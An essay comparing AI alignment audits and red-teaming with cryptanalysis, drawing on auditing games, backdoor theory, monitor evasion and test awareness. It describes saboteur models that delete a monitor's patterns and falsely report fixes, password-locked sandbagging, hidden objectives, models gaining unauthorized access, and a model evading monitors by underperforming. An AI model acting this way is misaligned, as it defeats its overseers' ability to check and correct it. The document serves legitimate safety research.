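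A third objection concerns the common practice of explaining events by goals, such as saying that a shop has food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and the camera footage is explained by saying that the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. This explains the footage equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The problem gets worse if the system delegates its work to people or to a new AI system. The reply agreed that ARC's methods could not guarantee the alignment of AI systems built by other AI systems.

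Some of Matolcsi's criticism is now out of date, since the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes much of the current agenda as newer than his posts. The main uncertainty is still whether finding good explanations for trained networks is practical. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director considers it very likely that such explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than half. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete, and sees a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

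## Red-teaming and audits as a counterpart to cryptanalysis

Nobody can yet explain a large trained network well enough to predict how it will fail, so developers look for failures by trying to cause them. Companies red-team their models and often run an alignment audit, a wider search for hidden or unintended behavior, shortly before a release. They cite clean results as evidence that a model is safe, much as cryptographers cite the failed attacks on AES. The strength of this evidence depends on the same conditions as in cryptography: an agreed test for a break, a target that outsiders can attack, skilled people with reasons to try, partial breaks that give warning, and publication.

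### What counts as a break

A recovered key or a forged signature settles whether a scheme is broken. Machine learning has had looser standards, even for a fairly well-defined kind of attack. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021) compared this field with two others, using figures credited to David Evans's keynote *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018):

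| Field | Usual success rate of attacks | Rate at which a defense counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 1/2 | 1 |

A cipher counts as broken when the attacker's chance of success doubles, even though that chance is still far too small to matter in practice. In machine learning, an attack that worked half the time was normal, and a defense counted as broken only if the attack always worked.

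Carlini said of the field, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". Just before that, the slides show two altered versions of a picture that are equally far from the original by a standard measure based on the squared changes to the pixels. Researchers often use such a distance to define how much an attacker may change, but two changes of the same size can look very different to a person, so the definition doesn't capture what people mean by a slight alteration. *A perspective on AI safety* observes that published defenses for language models can still look convincing until an attacker adapts to them and breaks them.

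Misalignment is harder to define than image misclassification. If a model writes a false report, an auditor has to decide whether the model was pursuing a hidden aim or made a mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the flaw themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret behavior, and another team tries to find it. A referee can score the result because the first team knows the answer.

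### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model whose objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

A later game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026), tested whether a lightweight version of an audit that Anthropic relies on would catch a saboteur. Anthropic uses its current models to help build the next ones, so a model that secretly sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. The company has cited its audits as evidence that such sabotage is unlikely.

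The researchers prepared five models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign. The other three were saboteurs, trained on records of a model that had been instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researchers removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning from these records, then trained the saboteurs to imitate the rest. One saboteur learned from examples of blatant sabotage, and two from examples that were meant to be subtle, though some were blatant. When a user asked one of the saboteurs to repair a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the patterns that the monitor searched for and reported that the problem was fixed.

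In the audit, an automated agent called Petri first tested the models in about 2,100 conversations built from about 700 starting instructions, and wrote reports with scores. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Bowman judged all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model a probability below 50%.

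The automated agent alone exposed only the blatant saboteur. It had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but it left these findings out when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of misbehavior. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This is good evidence that the audit can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide, but three saboteurs are too few to estimate how often it would fail. A method that catches 80% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about half the time. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because an auditor might have to detect it from average performance instead of a single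 incriminating conversation.

Auditors did much worse against a team trying to beat them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests. Such hiding could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The attacking team trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Under the game's rules, the password had to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. Three benign models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to attract false accusations.

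The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

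In the second phase, training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so it worked better for removing the flaw than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically.

Auditors can find suspicious behavior in a harmless model and wrongly flag it. Cryptanalysts rarely face this problem, because an attack that recovers keys can't succeed against a sound cipher by accident. An audit record therefore needs to include benign models and how often the auditors flagged them.

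### Measuring what an audit misses

In Bernstein's model of public review, the value of a clean record depends on d, the probability that reviewers find the flaw in a weak design. Cryptographers can't observe d directly, but audit researchers can measure it, at least for flaws they plant themselves.

Games with human auditors give too little data for this. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, point out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for reliable statistics. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, which can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. They built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors ranged from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.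 They then trained all the models not to confess to these behaviors.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less.

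The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from examples of the behavior and had received the stronger training, the average across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

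Bernstein's formula shows how much an audit's detection rate matters. Suppose that one in ten new models has a hidden behavior and, generously, that auditors never flag a clean model. If the audit catches 86.6% of the models with a hidden behavior, about 1.5% of the models that pass still have one. If it catches 22.2%, the figure is about 8%, so passing the audit is hardly any evidence that a model is clean.

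These grades of difficulty resemble the weakened ciphers that cryptanalysts attack, but they are harder to interpret. AES-128 has ten rounds, so an attack on seven leaves a margin of three. For audits, Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. A real hidden aim might also arise gradually in training and leave fewer traces than a planted one.

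Researchers can learn more from a failed defense if its designers state in advance what they assume about the model. *A perspective on AI safety* proposes turning stable experimental findings into explicit assumptions, deriving defenses from those assumptions, and using red-teaming to test the assumptions. When a defense breaks, researchers could then tell whether the defense was faulty or the model didn't behave as assumed.

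Better auditors may raise the success rates. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 until it matched a much stronger model, Opus 4.6, on their measures of audit quality. In their first attempts, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by comparing pairs of investigations and including targets with nothing to find. An AI auditor's report therefore needs checking, as the model's attack on AES did.

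### Closed models and redacted evidence

Anyone could download the specification of SIKE and attack it on their own computer. *AuditBench* released its models and training data, so outsiders can repeat or improve on its audits. But developers keep the weights of most frontier models private, so outsiders can usually study those models only through the access the developer allows.

Outside testers also often get access late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have used the model internally for a long time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It would benefit from this proposal because it is trying to become such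 an evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

Even evaluators with unusually good access may be unable to publish what they saw. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis.

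According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the kinds of evidence affected.

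Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But the loss to outsiders is large. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have chosen the same one. Kerckhoffs avoided this conflict by keeping only the key secret, since outsiders can judge a cipher's design without it. An AI company's trade secrets, however, can include facts that outsiders need to judge its claims.

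Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Reviewers with private access can also disagree publicly with a developer. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

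Cryptography itself may help with access. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project to test proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. This could make benchmark scores more trustworthy without exposing a company's model. But a benchmark is a fixed set of tests, so it can't replace attacks designed for a particular model.

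### Recognizing a good design

People will also have to judge proposals for aligning more capable AI systems, and some of those proposals may come from AI. *A minimal viable product for alignment* suggests building a system that can help invent better alignment techniques instead of trying to solve the whole problem beforehand. The plan depends on whether people can tell good research from bad.

One commenter on the post objected that an AI system trained to write proposals that reviewers like will also learn to fool them. Another gave an invented example in which 2^200 possible proposals look promising but only 2^100 are correct, so a proposal picked for looking promising would almost certainly be wrong. A critic of this counting argument replied that it would apply equally to proposals written by people.

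Another commenter worried that if good proposals were hard to recognize, nobody could convince others to use one. Wei Dai expected the opposite problem, that people would accept informal arguments too easily, and wrote that the history of philosophy and cryptography shows how often such arguments contain hidden flaws. Formal proofs only partly help, because an informal argument still has to connect the formal concepts to what people care about. Even if people learned to keep looking for flaws, they would not know when they could safely stop and run the system.

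A commenter replied that there is "basically no question" that recognizing good cryptosystems is easier than generating them, and thought it was also easier to recognize an attack, or a good argument that a definition is inadequate, than to come up with one. People make mistakes, but many of Dai's examples from cryptography had fairly obvious gaps, which researchers would have tried to close if AI had made the work easy.

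Dai answered that cryptographers spent most of their effort learning what a good cipher must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis. Designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much work. They still can't recognize a secure cipher with certainty, and Dai argued that if they could, finding one would be trivial by comparison. Dai also thought that cryptography was easier than alignment and that philosophy was a closer analogy.

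Much of this disagreement comes from confusing checking a reported flaw with establishing that a design has none. Checking a reported flaw is often quick, as it was for SIKE, but Dai is right that cryptographers can't establish that AES has no flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in their audits, where checking a suspicion was easy but forming the right one was hard. In one case, a model faked solutions by hardcoding the expected answers. A tool pointed to programming-contest problems inside the model, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior.

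Recent work on sabotaged research supports Dai's worry about reviewers. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, cite a benchmark on which people had trouble telling genuine research code from subtly sabotaged versions. In their own tests with AI judges, debate brought little or no improvement over a single judge. They got a better result by having many agents each investigate a specific way someone might have sabotaged the code. This raised a standard detection score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) by about 0.09, but the gain was within the range of chance.

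### Claims that can build an attack record

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company used it internally.
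4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

The last claim is best suited to an attack record. Researchers can plant subversive reasoning, count how often a monitor misses it, and let outsiders try to get more past it. Claims about narrow safeguards, such as that an email agent can't write to an outside address, are also suitable because anyone can check whether an attack succeeded. Researchers can also build a record for auditing methods if they keep testing them on new planted behaviors and on benign models.

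The first and third claims depend on evidence that companies hold. Outsiders could inspect the training process and the logs of internal use, but they can't attack past events. A clean log is only as informative as the monitoring that produced it, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

The second claim comes closest to alignment, but researchers can't yet build a record for it like the one behind AES. When auditors examine a real model, nobody knows whether it has a hidden aim, so their conclusion can't be checked against a known answer. A model that detects a test may also behave well only until the test ends. When an audit finds nothing, developers can reasonably lower their estimate of the chance that the model has the kinds of flaw that the same method has caught in blind auditing games. They have much less reason to do so for kinds of flaw that nobody has thought to plant in those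 games.

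## When the adversary is inside the system

In the encryption game, the attacker is an outsider, and an honest referee runs the real encryption program. The defender's advantage is a secret key. Reductions also depend on the attacker being an outsider. The reduction for RSA signatures works because the forger can't see how it produces its answers.

In alignment, the attacker may be the trained model itself. Such an inside adversary would be part of the system under test and work against the people who test or rely on it. The model reads every task, does the computation and writes the answer, so developers can't keep sensitive material from it the way a cipher's users keep the key from an eavesdropper. An encryption program in the same position would have both the message and the key, and could leak them no matter how hard the underlying mathematical problem was. The closest thing developers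 have to a secret key is knowing which situations are tests, and a capable model may be able to guess which ones are.

### Subverted compilers and random numbers

Computer scientists have long dealt with a weaker form of this problem, in which a person tampers with a component that others trust. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack through a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. He altered a compiler so that it added a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. He also made it detect when it was compiling its own source code and add both alterations to the new compiler. He could then remove the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler would still carry them, even though anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong. Real attackers have used similar methods. wiert.me's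 *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions cases involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

One remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the suspect one. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The method fails if the second compiler contains the same back door, and somebody still has to check the source code.

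A published standard can also hide a back door. Dual_EC_DRBG was a generator of random numbers, which programs need for making keys. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where sQ means Q added to itself s times. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the x value of sQ, then replaces s with the x value of sP. Predicting the next output seems infeasible unless someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from the output, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, and compute

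d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This reveals the next secret number, and with it all later outputs.

Whoever chose P and Q could easily have chosen d first. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that experts had long been suspicious of the generator, but NIST and two other bodies standardized it. Documents that Edward Snowden later leaked indicated that it was part of a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. In the 2006 version, the back door was hard to exploit if users mixed in extra input of their own. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a change to the standard in March 2007 removed this obstacle. Public review had shown that a back door was possible, but no test of the generator's output could show whether anybody knew d.

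Designers can avoid the suspicion by computing such constants from a public seed with a hash function, so that nobody knows a relation between them. Users then only have to trust the choice of seed.

### Encryption programs that leak their keys

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a manufacturer could build a device that leaks its users' secrets in a form only the manufacturer can read. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) defined a game for such attacks on encryption software. The attacker swaps the encryption program for a subverted one and wins if the replacement reveals messages and users can't tell its output from the real program's.

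A subverted encryption program can easily leak the user's key through its random choices. A typical encryption program draws a new random value for each message. The subverted program encrypts the message, then uses a secret function to compute one bit from the result. If that bit doesn't match the next bit of the key, the program draws another random value and tries again. This takes two tries on average. After 128 messages, anyone who knows the secret function can recover a 128-bit key from the ciphertexts, which look ordinary to everyone else.

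The defense is to have the program use a counter instead of a random value, so that for each key, message and counter there is only one ciphertext that the receiver can decrypt. If a subverted program outputs anything else, decryption fails and the receiver notices. But Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, found that this defense relied on a hidden assumption that the attacker would never accept even a rare decryption failure. If the attacker will accept one, the subverted program can behave correctly until it is given a message that the attacker chose in advance, and then output the key.

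All these remedies need something trustworthy to compare against, such as a clean compiler or a rule that allows only one correct ciphertext. AI developers have neither a trustworthy copy of a suspect model nor an exact description of how such a copy would behave.

### Structure that someone chose

Hashing a public seed doesn't fully prevent an attacker from manipulating constants either, because the attacker can try many seeds. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyzes an attacker who knows of a weakness in some elliptic curves and wants the public to adopt one of them. How much work the attacker must do depends partly on what the public will accept as a justification for a curve.

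Suppose one curve in a million has the secret weakness. If nobody chose the curve, the presumption of independence correctly puts the chance that it is weak at one in a million. But an attacker who tries a million seeds has a 63% chance of finding a weak curve, and one who tries ten million has a chance above 99.99%. The attacker then publishes only the successful seed. The hash function behaves as it always did, and the curve would still look random to anyone who didn't know about the weakness. The estimate fails because it ignores how the curve was selected.

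Training also selects one setting of the weights from an enormous number because that setting scores well. If developers keep training until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may get a model that behaves well or one whose bad behavior the monitor doesn't detect. It would then be a mistake to assume that the model's faults are unrelated to the monitor's, even though nobody planned the relation.

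*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of structure that defeats a detector. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that agree on every input except one. In its plain form, with 41 input bits, the second formula contains a part that switches on for only about one random input in a trillion, which a detector could watch for. But Read rearranged the formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checks one gate at a time finds nothing unusual, even on the input where the formulas differ.

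### Hiding and detecting backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model makes it behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Testing may be unable to find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide a backdoor using digital signatures. The attacker adds a circuit to the model that checks whether a few bits of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model misbehaves, so a billion clean tests provide almost no evidence about whether this backdoor exists. For some training methods, an attacker who tampers with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor even from people who see all the weights and training data.

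A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Vaikuntanathan describes a method for models that approximate simple functions. If the honest function f is linear, the defender can pick a random r and use the suspect model to compute f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). The model receives only random-looking inputs, so the trigger almost never reaches it. The method relies on f being simple, and nobody has shown that a general-purpose AI system computes anything so simple.

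Christiano and his coauthors, all then or previously at ARC, gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge a particular input when it arrives:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. The referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
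4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender could not tell an original function from an altered one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is small enough compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample, learns a new function from the results and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably misses every input where f and f* differ. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the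 suspect function's output. The proof shows that the defender's chance of error is at most about 15dε, so with d = 1,000 and ε = 10^-9 the defender is wrong less than twice in 100,000 games.

This strategy can take exponential time. Efficient defense is possible for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn, but not for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. To prove this limit, Christiano and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs. The attacker starts with a keyed function whose outputs look random, then makes an altered version with a damaged key that works on every input except the trigger, and a stored wrong answer for the trigger. After scrambling, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

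### What the backdoor results leave open

Such a scrambled circuit is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who install a trigger only through the labels of training examples. If training teaches the model a secret rule from 10,000 labeled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's training also fails.

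Kaneko compared two rules of the same form in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. It also assumes the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which developers usually lack when they don't know whether a model is misaligned.

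Some defenses look at how the model reaches its answer instead of learning a replacement. Christiano and colleagues prove that one such defense works for decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints and the backdoor changes at most a 2^-60 fraction of the outputs. If the trigger's path has *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one, the backdoor also changes the output for every input with the same answers to those questions. These inputs make up at least 2^-(*a*+*b*) of all inputs, so *a* + *b* is at least 60 and one of the paths has at least 30 questions. The chance that a random input takes such a long path in the original tree is at most about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, and the defender only has to count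 the questions on an input's path to detect the trigger.

ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where a model cooperates when signs of training are present but not when they are missing. Christiano and his coauthors point out that the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's trigger depends on its architecture and training rather than being drawn at random. A defense that learns a replacement model may also reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process produced it. They are more hopeful about defenses that detect the mechanism a model uses to recognize training, but have few examples.

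### Tests that the model recognizes

A misaligned model that can recognize a test has a trigger of this kind. Suppose it misbehaves with probability 0.5 in any test it doesn't recognize and always behaves well in a test it does. Over 20 independent tests, a model that recognizes none of them passes them all with probability

0.5^20,

or about one in a million. If it recognizes each test with probability 0.95, it passes a given test with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. It then passes all 20 with probability

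0.975^20,

or about 0.6.

If developers began with a 10% chance that the model was misaligned, and an aligned model always passes, the clean record leaves that chance at about 6%. If the model had been unable to recognize tests, the chance would have fallen to about one in ten million. Developers could reach that figure by running about 550 tests instead of 20, provided that the model recognizes each one independently. But tests often share a style. If a misaligned model has a 95% chance of recognizing the whole set at once, it has at least a 95% chance of passing, however many tests the set contains.

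Developers have begun to measure recognition from a model's internal activity as well as from what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. In November, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quoted later rates from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

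| Model | Audit transcripts showing test awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

For these later figures, an AI investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model counts the transcript only if awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a concrete choice. The rates therefore aren't comparable to the 0.95 in the example, which covers all recognition. They also don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost no estimate of that effect.

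A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated when told they were being tested. The models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. At Fable 5.2's rates, a model would get through 20 independent tasks without cheating about once in 4,000 attempts if it wasn't told about the benchmark, and about 23% of the time if it was. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task and a few days' work. Cheating on a task also doesn't imply a hidden plan against the developers.

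A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An auditor who finds that a model suspects a test therefore can't assume it would behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

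Sometimes developers discard the evidence. Anthropic did not report the full results for three extreme scenarios in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### AI systems as checkers

Developers increasingly use AI systems to test other AI systems, so the auditor could itself be the adversary. An untrusted auditor's report of a flaw is still useful, because people can confirm it, but a report of no flaw may only mean that the auditor was careless, dishonest or too weak to find one.

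The search for the cybersecurity incidents shows how this can go wrong without any dishonesty. Anthropic's first AI-run search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Investigators can confirm each incident from its transcript, but the conclusion that there was no fifth still depends on how well the filter and Claude worked.

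A checker can also be too weak for the model it checks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had used older models to look for loopholes in its training tasks, but they missed some that the newer model later exploited. An audit then found that about half the computer-use tasks rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training. Giving weaker models more computing time and better instructions has since helped them find more loopholes.

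The main behavioral audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it questioned the new model, and Mythos 5 also judged the results. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a basic flaw that Anthropic can't fix, since any automated audit will miss some things. He notes that Anthropic once deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in its rewards, and the model still passed the automated assessment with a slightly better overall score.

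Related checkers may share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws independently, only 1% of flaws get past both. If they are closely related and miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. Anthropic has tested for one kind of shared bias by asking models to grade bad behavior after telling them that either Claude or another company's model was responsible. Mythos 5.1 graded Claude more leniently by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. This suggests little open favoritism, but the test doesn't measure whether related models overlook the same flaws.

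Using checkers from different developers would help in the same way as using a second compiler, though the comparison is inexact because two sound compilers should ultimately produce identical output, while two honest checkers can disagree. Developers can get more from an untrusted checker by asking for results that others can verify, such as a working attack or a formal proof, and by planting known flaws to see how many it reports.

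### Whether to assume an adversary

Cryptographers assume the worst about attackers because real attackers exist and choose their targets. A trained model is not an adversary by default. Nobody builds it to sabotage its developers, and most of its failures may be ordinary mistakes. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* observes that current models seem to understand human instructions and intentions reasonably well most of the time. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. These attempts were aimed at completing the user's task, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

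A finding of no deception, like any report that a checker found nothing, may mean that the checker missed something, so the case for a low risk has to rest partly on other evidence. In the example with 20 tests, if developers have good reason to start with a 0.1% chance of misalignment instead of 10%, passing every test lowers it to about 0.06%. Nearly all the reassurance then comes from the starting estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in this way that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Besides the alignment assessment, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, and the details of how the company trained its current models. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

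Developers also have more access to a model than any employer has to a human insider. They can copy it, restore an earlier version, run it thousands of times from the same starting point and record every number it computes. *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* describes a method for turning some of these numbers into words. One copy of the model supplies the internal activity, a second describes it in text, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description captured the activity. The method detected test awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark.

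This access makes a model less like a subverted program inside a sealed device, but doesn't remove the problem. The descriptions come from copies of a model, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that a person will understand the text correctly. The training record may help more. In ARC's scrambled circuit, a defender who had the original, undamaged key could easily detect the trigger. Developers may have something comparable, since they can keep the training data and every intermediate version of the model. Christiano and colleagues propose studying games that give the defender such information, to learn whether it would make detection feasible.

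## Safety margins, replacement and the number of chances

Cryptographers often misjudge attackers, but most of these mistakes have done users little harm. One reason is that a cipher usually has some strength to spare. People can also replace it, often before anyone can attack it in practice, and researchers increasingly attack new designs before the public depends on them. AI developers who lack these protections need better evidence than cryptographers do, because their mistakes may do more harm.

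### Margins that are cheap to raise

Each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every key. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so encrypting with the longer key takes about 40% more work, while trying every key takes 2^128 times as much. The rounds also provide a safety margin, since the best attacks on AES-128 work against only seven of its ten rounds.

A margin of this kind can wear away. The hash function SHA-1 processes each block of a message in 80 steps, and cryptanalysts spent years looking for collisions, pairs of messages with the same hash, in shortened versions. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, list what these attacks cost:

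| Steps attacked | Cost in SHA-1 computations |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2^35 |
| 70 | 2^44 |
| 73 | 2^50.7 |
| 75 | 2^57.7 |
| 80 (all) | 2^63.1 |

Between 64 and 75 steps, each further step multiplied the computation an attack needed by about four. Each of the last five steps only doubled it, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier attacks would have overestimated the remaining margin.

A safety margin helps only against attacks it slows down. Larger parameters did not protect SIKE, and extra rounds don't stop timing attacks on AES.

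Nobody has found a quantity in AI training that works like key length. Adding monitors looks promising at first. If each monitor independently misses 10% of sabotage attempts, k monitors together miss a fraction 0.1^k, and each new monitor is worth about three key bits. But suppose 1% of attempts exploit a blind spot that all the monitors share. The fraction missed is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^k,

which never falls below 1%, however many monitors the developers add.

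Training a model with more computing power reliably makes it more capable, but this would also make a misaligned model more capable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of monitoring evasion, Astra sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming.

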